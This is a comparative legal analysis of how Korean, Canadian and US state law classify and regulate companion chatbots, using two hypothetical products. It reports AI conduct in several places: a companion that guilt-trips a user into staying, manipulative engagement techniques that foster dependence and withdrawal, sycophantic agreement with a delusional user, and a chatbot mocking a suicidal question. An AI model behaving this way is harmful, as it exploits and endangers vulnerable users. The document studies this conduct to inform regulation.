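The GDPR applies to Product A from the first time a user confides in it. Consumer law applies to how the provider sells the app and, on the broader reading of "transactional decision", to how the provider keeps users talking. The KIDS Act would apply if minors could access the app, so the provider could avoid Article 14 by using an effective age check to keep the service adults-only.

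The change of trigger makes more difference for Product B. A user's attachment to it does not affect its tier under the AI Act, but the KIDS Act would cover it as a general conversational chatbot if minors could use it. The DSA's strictest duties could also apply if enough people used it to search the web.

These triggers give providers less certainty. A company can decide its product's intended purpose before launch, but it may learn only later that children are using the product or that its model has started producing manipulative responses. Each law also covers only one aspect of the relationship between user and chatbot. Consumer law could not easily be applied to the ordinary warmth that made Product B's adult user dependent. The GDPR governs the information the assistant stores about her, and the KIDS Act would have protected her only until she turned 18.

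## Does Korea treat companion chatbots as high-impact AI?

Korea does not normally treat companion chatbots as high-impact AI. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies its heaviest duties to AI in listed areas such as energy, transport and hiring, and the list does not include companionship. Most companion chatbots are subject only to disclosure and labelling duties. Korean politicians and regulators have proposed rules for chatbots that form relationships with users, mostly outside the AI Basic Act.

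*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives a detailed account of the Act, which some translators call the AI Framework Act. Park is a law professor and critic of the Act who helped draft proposals to amend it.

### The definition of high-impact AI

A system has to meet both parts of the definition. It must be likely to have a significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to pose a risk to them. Someone must also use it in one of the areas that the Act lists:

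- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities;
- healthcare delivery and medical devices;
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigation or arrest;
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights or obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions;
- transport;
- decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as who qualifies for a service;
- assessment of children from preschool to secondary school.

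The list ends with a catch-all for other areas with a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights "as prescribed by Presidential Decree" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). The government could therefore add companion chatbots by decree, without asking the National Assembly to change the Act. Park describes the enforcement decree and the ministry's guidelines but mentions no such addition, and nothing about companions or emotional dependence.

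Under Article 33, providers must check for themselves whether a product is high-impact before offering it. They may also ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which must then confirm whether the product is high-impact. The ministry can set up an expert committee for advice.

The ministry's classification guideline is much narrower than the Act. Park counts 13 uses in it, several of which qualify only if fully automated, such as hiring without human involvement. The ministry has said that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify, and that the rules are aimed at future risks.

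### Why a companion chatbot falls outside the list

Product A, the dedicated companion app, might well meet the first part of the definition, because a chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user can put a life at risk. The Act does not require the provider to have intended that risk.

Product A doesn't meet the second part because it doesn't assess pupils or decide whether anyone gets a job, a loan or a public service. Adding voice calls with sadness detection could make it high-risk in the EU but not high-impact in Korea, because the Korean list covers biometric analysis only for criminal investigation or arrest.

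Healthcare is the high-impact area that comes closest to covering companion chatbots. The guideline includes healthcare services in which medical staff can't actively intervene, so a provider that offered its chatbot as a therapist working without clinicians might have to ask the ministry whether it is high-impact. The guideline covers only medical devices in the highest risk class, so a chatbot that qualified as a medical device would probably still fall outside it. The decree also exempts digital medical products from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with medical law.

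A provider whose chatbot is not classed as high-impact AI avoids the duties in Article 34, which include a risk management plan, human oversight, records and a user protection plan. The user protection plan would be the most useful against relational harm, because the ministry's guidance on it covers monitoring a system while it is in use and acting on users' feedback. The duty to explain a system's "final results" and the criteria behind them would help much less, since a companion chatbot produces no final result.

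### Disclosure, labelling and large models

Companion chatbots that run on language models are generative AI, so Article 31 applies to them whether or not they are high-impact. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, providers must tell users in advance that a product uses AI and indicate that its output is AI-generated. They must also make clear to users when sound, images or video that could be mistaken for real are artificial. That rule would cover a companion with a lifelike voice.

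The disclosure and labelling rules are easy to comply with. According to Park, the decree lets providers disclose the use of AI in the terms of service, in a manual or on the screen, and label output that stays inside the app with just a logo or a line of text in the interface. Park doubts that such a general disclosure amounts to the advance notice the Act requires.

Article 32 adds safety duties for systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and carries a risk of broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The provider must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report to the ministry.

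When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold and only a few American ones seemed likely to have. These duties could therefore apply to a leading general-purpose assistant but would not cover a companion app built on a smaller model. Park also calls the ministry's safety guideline broad and ambiguous, so a provider could dispute whether it has to assess growing emotional dependence as a risk.

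### Users and affected persons

The Act mostly protects "users", meaning people or organisations that receive an AI product or service, and does much less for "affected persons". Park gives the example of hiring software that a developer makes and a reseller supplies to a company, which uses it to assess a job applicant. Under the ministry's interpretation, the company is the user whom the developer and reseller must protect, while the applicant is only an affected person. The main provision for affected persons requires providers of high-impact AI to "endeavor" to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but there is no fine for failing to do so.

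Park objects that a law on risky technology should protect everyone the technology affects, as environmental law does. The objection is strong for the job applicant, but the person most at risk from a companion chatbot is usually the user, whom the Act does protect. However, the Act leaves companion chatbots out of the category with the strongest protections.

The presidential council on AI strategy has told the ministry to amend the Act so that it protects affected persons instead of users. This could help a companion user's family, as long as the new definition still includes people who use a system themselves. Park would prefer to protect ordinary users by updating consumer law first, to avoid overlapping rules.

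### Limits on enforcement

The maximum fine is KRW 30 million, or about $20,000. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A provider that neglected its other high-impact duties would therefore risk a fine only if it disobeyed an order. The Act bans no AI practices outright, so it has no equivalent of the EU ban on manipulation.

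The ministry will also hold off on fines for at least a year, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. During that time, it will investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage. A teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot could qualify. But unless the chatbot was high-impact or ran on a very large model, the ministry would mainly check disclosures and labels, which probably had little to do with the death.

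### Too narrow or too vague?

According to Park, civil society groups including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy campaigned for a stronger, EU-style law with banned practices. In January 2026 they said the Act ignored citizens' safety and human rights. Digital Today reports similar criticism from experts in universities and civil society, who thought the Act leaned towards promoting industry.

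Companies have complained more about vagueness and paperwork. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for a clearer definition of high-risk AI in 2021. When the Act took effect, Bizhankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* reported that the criteria for high-impact AI still left room for interpretation. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), a paper for the American think tank ITIF, argues that the high-impact designation adds administrative work without making companies more accountable.

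Both criticisms have some merit, because the ministry made the category more predictable largely by narrowing it. For companion chatbots, the narrowness is the bigger problem, because providers can be fairly confident that their chatbots are outside the list. The uncertainty is mostly about products that resemble healthcare.

### From Iruda to Zeta

In December 2020, five years before the Act took effect, the Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a companion chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. The company suspended Iruda within weeks, after it made hateful remarks about minorities and people objected to its training on private messages.

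In April 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties totalling KRW 103.3 million on Scatter Lab under the Personal Information Protection Act, after finding that the company had used messages from customers of its other apps without proper consent. The total was more than three times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. As with Italy's fine against Replika's developer, the penalties did not depend on whether anyone had become attached to the chatbot.

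Scatter Lab later relaunched Iruda. It also took part in the work of KISO, the Korean internet industry's self-regulatory body. KISO published a voluntary ethics guideline for chatbots, which it called the first by a private body in Korea (KISO, 2023). Scatter Lab now runs Zeta, the country's most popular app for talking to AI characters. In August 2026, Zeta had about 924,000 teenage users, 58% of its monthly users, according to the ZDNet Korea report *'AI 친구' 찾는 10대 수십만명…청소년 보호 입법 첫발* (이, 2026).

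The same report describes a survey by the children's charity ChildFund Korea of 3,300 young people aged 14 and over. About a third had confided in a generative AI chatbot when they were struggling or depressed. The survey doesn't show whether this use harms them.

### The National Assembly Research Service's reports

The National Assembly Research Service, which advises Korea's parliament, published a paper on 29 December 2025, before the AI Basic Act took effect. It found that the country's safeguards against emotional dependence on conversational AI were insufficient. According to MLex's *South Korea lacks adequate controls for AI chat services, report says* (2025), the service recommended making it easier for users to recognise that they are talking to AI, restricting the advice that chatbots give, and amending the Act. It cited laws in California and Illinois as examples.

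Like the EU's transparency duty, clearer notices would do little to reduce dependence. The Research Service's second report, published in July 2026, focused more closely on users' relationships with chatbots. According to Financial News' *"Good job, I'm on your side"... AI that hooks children on emotions* (2026), the report traced the risks to the services' design as well as to harmful content. It described three tactics: repeated praise and empathy, a simulated bond that seems to deepen, and questions and notifications that draw users back.

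The second report also found that Korean law mostly addresses problems after they occur, for instance by removing posts, and protects minors inconsistently. The Personal Information Protection Act has special rules for children under 14, while the Youth Protection Act covers people under 19. The Research Service recommended requiring providers to manage risks from the design stage and setting legal standards for addictive features. Its argument is based largely on how young people develop and how the services work, which supports precaution more strongly than it shows that these features cause lasting harm.

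### Proposals for new rules

None of the bills to amend the AI Basic Act described in 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, would add companion chatbots to the high-impact list. 안 counted nine bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would make AI that manages workers high-impact, and another would add children to the groups the Act treats as vulnerable.

The government has acknowledged the concern in general terms. Several ministries jointly issued ethics principles on 21 August that name excessive dependence on AI and weakened human autonomy as problems (관계부처 합동, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, 2026). The principles do not change how the AI Basic Act classifies any product.

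The more specific proposals would mostly work through other laws:

| Proposal | Chatbots covered | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection package, introduced by Cho In-cheol in June 2026 | Generative AI chatbots used by minors | Age checks, a guardian's consent, limits on use, and reporting of emergencies such as suicide risk |
| Youth Protection Act bill, introduced on 6 November 2026 | "Relational AI services" | Official review of a service's design, and criminal penalties for ignoring an order to stop |
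| AI user protection law, outlined on 30 November 2026 | All AI services, with extra duties for relational AI | Limits on designs that cause emotional dependence, crisis response, age checks |

The science and technology committee was due to consider Cho's package for the first time on 8 September. Its main provisions would amend the Network Act, which governs online services, while its change to the AI Basic Act would only require national AI policy to take account of children. Time limits may not be what young people most need, since only 6.2% in the charity's survey chose them as the most necessary protection, while 28.9% chose blocking dangerous questions and answers.

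The November bill has the clearest definition of a companion. According to 정's *지스타 간판 된 AI 게임…국내는 '설계' 심의, EU는 '결함' 묻는다* (2026), it covers generative AI services that have a human-like name, personality and emotional expression and form a bond through repeated conversation. The Youth Protection Committee would examine how a service builds relationships, uses memory, prolongs conversations and encourages payment. It could also consider whether the service uses the bond to isolate a young person. These criteria address relational harm much more directly than anything in the AI Basic Act, but the bill excludes services for tasks such as customer support, translation and help with studying.

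The Korea Media and Communications Commission, the media regulator, is planning the user protection law. 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*, reports that the outline would forbid any AI service from exploiting users' vulnerabilities or obstructing users who try to stop using it. A chatbot that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye might breach both rules. Penalties would depend on the company's revenue, which would make them heavier than the fines in the AI Basic Act.

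When researchers presented the outline, industry representatives worried about overlapping laws. A lawyer for Wrtn, which runs Zeta's main rival, Crack, argued that a statute can't realistically regulate design features one by one, and suggested trying self-regulation first. The lawyer has a point, because little research shows which features cause harm. Wrtn has announced that from early 2027 teenagers will need a guardian's consent to use Crack for more than three hours a day.

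But voluntary safeguards have not always worked. At a parliamentary hearing on 12 October, the legislator Kim Seon-min presented tests of character-chat services with their youth protection mode switched on. When the tester asked "Should I die?", a chatbot mocked the question (안 and 서 (2026), in *AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'…"민원 119건 중 76건 검토 중" 늑장*). One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a serious failure in a mode designed for young users. At the same hearing, the media regulator's chair agreed in principle that the law needed changing (안 and 서 (2026), in *이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"…김종철 "법 개정·보완 노력*).

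### Where Products A and B fall

Product A is generative AI but not high-impact AI. Its provider must disclose the use of AI, label the output and make clear that the persona's voice is artificial if people could mistake it for a real one. The provider has no safety duties under Article 32 if the system is below the computing threshold. Product A would probably count as a relational AI service under the November bill, because it has a persona and forms a bond through repeated conversation.

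The provider of Product B, the general-purpose assistant, has the same disclosure and labelling duties. As in the EU, the product's classification doesn't depend on its user's job applications or her attachment to it. Park notes that the guidelines leave unclear whether general-purpose models can be high-impact because of how others use them, and the presidential council wants the ministry to expressly exclude them from the high-impact category. If Product B is large enough to meet the tests in Article 32, its provider must also manage safety risks.

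The November bill might not cover Product B even if its user were 15, because the provider sells it for work and study. The media regulator's outline would protect the user more, because its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would apply to every AI service and to users of any age. Its extra duties on emotional dependence would apply only if the regulator classed Product B as relational.

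## How would Canada regulate companion chatbots?

Canada has no law in force that assigns companion chatbots to a risk tier. A bill that lapsed in January 2025 would have regulated AI mainly by its intended use and placed few duties on most companion apps. The government now proposes to regulate chatbots through an online safety law, Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would cover chatbots that can simulate a lasting relationship with a user, whatever purpose their providers market them for. As of early December 2026, a House of Commons committee is still examining it.

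### High-impact systems in the lapsed AI bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government tabled in June 2022. The original text left the criteria for a high-impact system to later regulations, and companies and members of parliament asked for more clarity. In response, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) sent a parliamentary committee a list of seven classes, among many other amendments. A system would be high-impact if it was reasonable to conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within a class.

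| Proposed class | Would it have covered a companion chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Employment decisions, such as hiring and pay | No |
| Decisions about who receives a service, at what cost and in what order | No |
| Use of biometric information to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind | Only if it analysed something like the user's voice or face |
| Moderating or ranking content on online platforms | Probably not |
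| Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Possibly, if the provider meant it to give health advice |
| Decisions by courts and administrative bodies | No |
| Helping police to enforce the law | No |

The department called equality and freedom from discrimination the cornerstone of the Act, which helps explain why so much of the list concerns decisions about people. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board policy on federal institutions' own use of AI, applies only to decision-making, so it does not cover companion chatbots.

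The health class came closest to covering companions. The department wanted it to include systems that give physical or mental health advice directly to Canadians over the internet. A chatbot sold as a substitute for a therapist would probably have been high-impact. But if its provider's claims had made it a medical device, it would have been excluded from the class, because Health Canada already assesses such devices. In the EU, by contrast, a medical claim can make a chatbot high-risk.

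The department included content ranking because it worried that social media algorithms develop feedback loops that can harm people psychologically, especially children. A companion chatbot that learns what keeps someone talking could develop similar loops, but the class covered only systems that moderate or rank content, and a companion mostly writes its own content. The 2023 list did not include a class for companionship, though Cabinet could have added one by regulation after considering how severe and widespread the harm might be.

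### Psychological harm and general-purpose systems

The Act's definition of harm included "physical or psychological harm to an individual", damage to property and economic loss. Isolation or dependence could have qualified if it damaged someone's mental health. But the definition did not determine which systems were high-impact, so psychological harm mattered only once a system was in a regulated category and its provider had to assess the risks.

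Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, told the committee that the definition needed to be wider, according to the record on openparliament.ca. His example was the damage the Cambridge Analytica scandal did to democracy, so widening the definition to cover damage of that kind would have done little for companion users, whose problem was the list of classes.

General-purpose assistants would have had duties of their own. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, merged the amendments into the original text. Their version defines a general-purpose system as one designed for many fields and purposes, including some that nobody contemplated during its development. Before launch, the provider would have had to:

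- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use;
- take measures against the resulting risks of harm, and test whether they worked;
- build in features that allow human oversight;
- have a qualified third party assess its compliance.

The provider would also have had to monitor the system for harm after launch. If it had reason to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, even indirectly, it would have had to investigate. If it confirmed the suspicion, it would have had to report to a new AI and Data Commissioner and stop operating the system until it had better safeguards. The department's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm, so emotional dependence might not have counted.

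These duties would have applied to Product B, the general-purpose assistant whose user came to call it her partner. So many people now use assistants for company that companionship is a foreseeable use, and the provider would have had to consider the psychological risks. The duties would probably not have applied to Product A, the dedicated companion app, because it has one purpose. The company that supplied its underlying model might have had to consider companion apps as a foreseeable use. But Product A's own provider, which chose the persona and the unprompted messages, would have had to tell users that they were talking to AI only if they could foreseeably mistake it for a person. The Act would therefore have regulated the general-purpose assistant more strictly than the companion app.

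### A definition based on what a chatbot can do

The government took up chatbots again after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. Owen and Hayes (2026), of McGill University, told ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations months before the attack. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. Owen and Hayes recommended reviving a lapsed online-harms bill and adding chatbots to it.

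Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, largely follows that advice. It would create a Digital Safety Act and a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot service is an AI system that:

- communicates over the internet;
- is available in Canada through a public website or app;
- gives adaptive, human-like replies in conversation;
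- can be used, over several interactions or sessions, "to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user";
- generates replies that its developer or operator has not fully determined in advance.

Canada's definition would depend on whether a chatbot is capable of simulating a relationship, which may resemble friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support. A provider could not avoid the definition by advertising its product for office work, whereas it largely can under the EU AI Act.

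The blogger arcanistzed, in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, thinks the definition likely covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI. This seems right, and the definition may cover many more systems, because almost any assistant built on a modern language model can play a friend if a user asks, including a phone company's billing assistant. Cabinet could exclude systems that serve only a purpose listed in regulations, and would probably need to do so often.

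The definition may also be too narrow. As arcanistzed points out, it doesn't clearly cover AI toys, because a child talks to the toy itself and not to a website or app. Toys are among the few companions that could be high-risk in the EU.

A chatbot that meets the definition would have duties only if it were also a "regulated" service. It would qualify if it reached a user threshold, which Cabinet has yet to set and which may differ between types of chatbot. Cabinet could also designate a smaller chatbot if satisfied that it poses "a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada". This is the closest the bill comes to a risk tier, but the designation would apply to individual products rather than categories of use. Cabinet could use this power against a small companion app with a bad record, but only if it knew about the app.

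### Harmful content and crises

According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the duty to act responsibly has three main parts: reducing the risk of harmful content, responding to crises and reducing the risk of harmful behaviour.

The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content:

- intimate content that someone communicates without consent;
- content that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor;
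- content that induces a child to harm themselves;
- content used to bully a child;
- content that foments hatred;
- content that incites violence;
- terrorist or violent extremist content.

The list also applies to social media, so apart from content about self-harm, it has little to do with the risks of companionship. For example, a chatbot could gradually replace all of a teenager's friends without producing any of the seven kinds of content on the list.

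The crisis rule fits chatbots much better. It applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must then immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user interact with a human. Before launch, a provider can test whether its chatbot does this, and the rule would protect adults as well as children.

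The rule still depends on the chatbot detecting suicidal intent. Someone may hint at suicide over several weeks without saying anything that a system would treat as an expression of intent. The bill also does not specify when the conversation may resume. A sudden interruption could feel like a rejection to a person who relies on the chatbot every night, so it needs careful design, but this risk does not justify removing the requirement.

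The bill would not require providers to report dangerous users to the police. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and the minister would later have to review whether to make reporting mandatory. Owen and Hayes had warned against relying on mandatory reporting, because companies would have to monitor private conversations at scale and the police would learn of a danger only once it was imminent.

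### Dependence and sycophancy

The rules on harmful behaviour go further than any of the content rules. Providers would have to take adequate measures against the risk that a chatbot will:

- pose as a human in a way likely to mislead a user, or otherwise deceive people about being AI;
- pose as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and give advice on which a user could reasonably be expected to rely;
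- use "manipulative engagement techniques" to encourage an emotional attachment that may lead the user to withdraw socially or disconnect from reality;
- encourage suicide, self-harm or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

Mehta (2026) writes in *Who controls the chatbot?* that the bill would regulate how some chatbots behave "across sustained interactions with users" as well as what they say. The concern with sustained interactions applies mainly to the rule on attachment. A chatbot can break any of the other rules in a single reply, for example by claiming to be a psychiatrist and telling the user to stop taking her medication.

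The attachment rule addresses relational harm directly, and it would be easier to apply than the EU ban on manipulation. The Commission would only have to show that a technique might encourage withdrawal or a loss of contact with reality, and that the provider had not done enough about the risk. It would not have to identify a decision that the chatbot distorted or prove that significant harm was likely. The studies of companion users may be good enough to support a rule about what a technique might do, even though they can't establish whether chatbots cause isolation.

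Under the bill, a technique must encourage attachment in a way that could also lead to social withdrawal or a break with reality, so dependence alone is not enough. Someone who sleeps badly and spends too much on an app, but still sees her friends, might fall outside the rule. The law firm Gowling WLG summarises the rule more broadly than the text, as covering techniques that foster "emotional dependence or social withdrawal".

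The bill also doesn't define a manipulative engagement technique, so it is unclear whether ordinary warmth could count.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, is another gap. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, thinks the government will need to go further to address it (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The bill's text supports his view. For example, if a man becomes convinced that his neighbours are spying on him and an assistant agrees with him every evening, he may well lose touch with reality. The rule would not apply unless the assistant also used a manipulative technique to encourage an emotional attachment.

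The Commission could close this gap without a new law, because it would have the power to add types of harmful behaviour by regulation. It would have to decide when agreement becomes harmful, which is difficult because a user who has just lost her job may need sympathy more than correction. But a regulation on sycophancy could be more precise than a general ban on manipulation, because providers can already test how often a model endorses false beliefs.

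### Safety plans and penalties

Each provider of a regulated chatbot would have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan would set out the provider's assessment of the risks, its measures against them and its evidence that those measures work. It would also summarise any research the provider had done on harmful behaviour or on design features that pose a risk of significant psychological harm.

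The requirement to report research could be useful because it covers behaviour that is not on the bill's list. A provider that had studied sycophancy, or compared the effects of different farewells, would have to tell the Commission what it found. However, the bill does not require providers to do such research, and a company might avoid studies whose results it would have to report. The published version of the plan may also leave out confidential scientific information.

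Outside researchers would get less access to data than they need. The Commission could order a provider to share data with accredited organisations, but only data listed in the inventory that accompanies the plan. The inventory excludes the content of users' conversations with the chatbot, which protects people who have confided in it but leaves researchers without the best evidence of how relationships with chatbots develop.

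A provider that breached its duties could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, highlights a higher maximum of 5% of revenue or C$20 million. That maximum applies to offences such as disobeying an order from the Commission, not to an initial failure to prevent manipulation. A provider would have a defence if it exercised due diligence, so one bad conversation would not normally lead to a penalty.

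Anyone in Canada could tell the Commission about a chatbot's harmful behaviour. But the bill's formal complaints process, which can lead to an order to remove content, covers only certain sexual content on social media. A parent who reported that a chatbot was isolating her son would not be entitled to a ruling.

### Online-harms law or a transparency law?

Owen and Hayes argue for regulating chatbots through online-harms law for two main reasons. Chatbots pose many of the same risks as social media, but with less transparency and no Canadian regulator. The earlier online-harms bill also offered a ready-made structure, with a commission, a duty to act responsibly and a duty to protect children. With such a regulator, the government would already have known how OpenAI decided when to call the police and would not have had to summon its executives to explain.

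The practical argument is stronger. The comparison with social media works for violent or sexual content, but much less well for companionship, where the danger doesn't come from what other people post. Neither of the brief's two cases, the Tumbler Ridge attack and the sexualised images that people made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, involves a user who was harmed by growing attached to a chatbot. But the proposal to regulate design decisions before harm occurs suits this kind of harm too, and the bill's attachment rule shows that online-harms law can address it.

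Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, favours a separate transparency law for AI. It could require companies to disclose how they test their chatbots, when they intervene in a conversation and what they know about the chatbots' effects. This approach has some appeal because little is known about which design features cause harm. It would also avoid tying chatbots to the most contested parts of Bill C-34, its restrictions on social media accounts for under-16s and its treatment of hate speech.

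The safety plans in Bill C-34 would provide much of the same information as a disclosure rule, and the Commission could then order a provider to change its product. That power seems worth having for companion chatbots, because disclosure alone would not stop a provider from using guilt to keep people talking.

Geist's (2026) objections to the bill itself, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, are harder to dismiss. He criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations and relying on a regulator that does not yet exist. His main concern is the age limit for social media, which would take effect before services could earn an exemption. The chatbot provisions are somewhat clearer, because Parliament would define the main types of harmful behaviour itself. But the number of users that would bring a chatbot under the law is still unknown, and so is the standard for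 "adequate" measures. For social media, the bill lists factors for judging whether measures against harmful content are adequate, including their effectiveness and the size of the service, but it has no such list for chatbots.

Some supporters of the bill share this concern. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of an AI safety organisation, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

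### What remains to be decided

Cabinet and the Commission would divide the remaining decisions. Cabinet would set the user thresholds, designate smaller chatbots, exclude some purposes, define "significant psychological or physical harm" and decide when the law takes effect. The Commission would specify safety measures, design features to protect children and further types of harmful behaviour. Gowling WLG counts at least 31 subjects on which the Commission could make regulations and at least 19 decisions for Cabinet.

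The bill mentions parental controls and account options for children, but the Commission could require companion chatbots to have other "age-appropriate design features". It might, for example, limit unprompted messages or simulated affection for users under 18. The minimum age of 16 would not apply to standalone chatbots. If Cabinet applied it to Snapchat, a 15-year-old would lose her account and access to its My AI chatbot, but she could still use a companion app.

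Bill C-34 is some way from becoming law. The House of Commons debated it in October 2026, and the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can largely decide which amendments pass. The bill would then need final approval from the House and the Senate.

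An amendment proposed by Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary could strengthen the rules on dependence. She advised the committee to say explicitly that safety plans must address addictive design and "interactive safeguards", among other things. MediaPolicy.ca presents this as a change for social media, the focus of most of the debate. It would be at least as useful for chatbots, because their plans would otherwise focus on the behaviour the bill already lists.

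Setting up the regulator will take longer still. Geist reports that during the debate, a Conservative MP cited government estimates of 12 to 18 months or more before the Commission could make regulations or issue guidance. Cabinet could start the chatbot duties sooner, because it sets the user thresholds. Providers would then have to take "adequate" measures against manipulation before any regulations or guidance explained what "adequate" means.

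### Products A and B under Bill C-34

Product A clearly meets the definition of a chatbot service because its purpose is to simulate a relationship. Its provider has duties only if the app reaches the user threshold or Cabinet designates it.

If Product A is regulated, the 40-year-old woman who says goodnight to it at eleven would have a much better case than under the EU ban. The chatbot's claim that it will be alone without her is plausibly a manipulative engagement technique, and it helps maintain her attachment. The Commission would still have to show that the technique could lead to social withdrawal, and 45 extra minutes of chatting late at night might not keep her from seeing other people. Six months of such nights would make that easier to show. The provider would also have to explain what it had done to prevent these replies.

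Product B also meets the definition because its user has already shown that it can simulate a lasting relationship. A popular assistant would probably exceed the threshold, so its provider would need crisis measures, a safety plan and protection against manipulative behaviour.

The assistant's user might still get little help with her dependence on it. She has mostly stopped seeing her friends, which is the kind of withdrawal the bill describes, but the assistant never pressed her to stay. The Commission would have to argue that the assistant's ordinary warmth was a manipulative technique, or make a regulation that covers it. If the provider had studied how that warmth affects users, it would at least have to report the findings.

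## Which chatbots count as companions under US state laws?

State companion laws cover most dedicated companion apps, but they differ on general-purpose assistants. California's law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which probably includes most assistants. New York's 2025 law applies to systems designed to simulate a relationship and exempts tools designed and sold mainly for work. Colorado and a few other states cover almost any public chatbot that simulates human conversation. Twelve states have enacted companion laws, most of which take effect in 2027.

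### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was an American counterpart to the EU's high-risk tier. It defined a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. According to the National Law Review, these were decisions about access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A companion chatbot doesn't make any of these decisions.

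The Act also excluded technology that talks to consumers in natural language to inform them, make recommendations and answer questions, as long as a use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). This exclusion comes at the end of a list that includes spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters. It describes a source of information better than it describes a companion, but a companion app wouldn't have needed the exclusion.

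The Act never took effect. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, before the Act's start date of 30 June, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's replacement AI law drops the "high-risk" category but still applies only to decisions about people. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that businesses use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. According to EPIC, a privacy group, people will have limited rights to correct their data and ask for human review after an adverse decision. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending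 challenge by xAI could delay it.

Colorado regulated chatbots in a separate law, which Governor Polis signed on 29 May (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*). Within about two weeks, the state had narrowed its general law on harm from automated decisions and adopted specific rules for chatbots.

Other states have also found chatbot laws easier to pass. In 2025, bills modelled on Colorado's AI Act failed in Connecticut and Virginia, while states enacted five chatbot laws, according to MLex. In 2026, Connecticut dropped the broad Colorado model and passed a narrower AI law with chatbot rules. But Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill and sent it to the Assembly in June.

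### What California and New York mean by a companion

California and New York have the two oldest companion laws, and their definitions differ in ways that matter for general-purpose assistants.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" |
| Features in the definition | Human-like replies and features, and the ability to sustain a relationship | Memory, unprompted questions about emotions, and ongoing dialogue about personal matters |
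| Exempt work tools | Those "used only for" listed functions | Those "primarily designed and marketed for" listed functions |
| Other exemptions | Customer service, limited game characters and some voice devices | Customer service and internal business use |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 for most duties | 5 November 2025 |

California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The law firm ZwillGen contrasts this with the EU AI Act, because SB 243 can apply to a chatbot that wasn't designed to meet emotional needs. The firm thinks the California law likely covers any language model that can hold a conversation over several turns and show human-like qualities when a user prompts it to.

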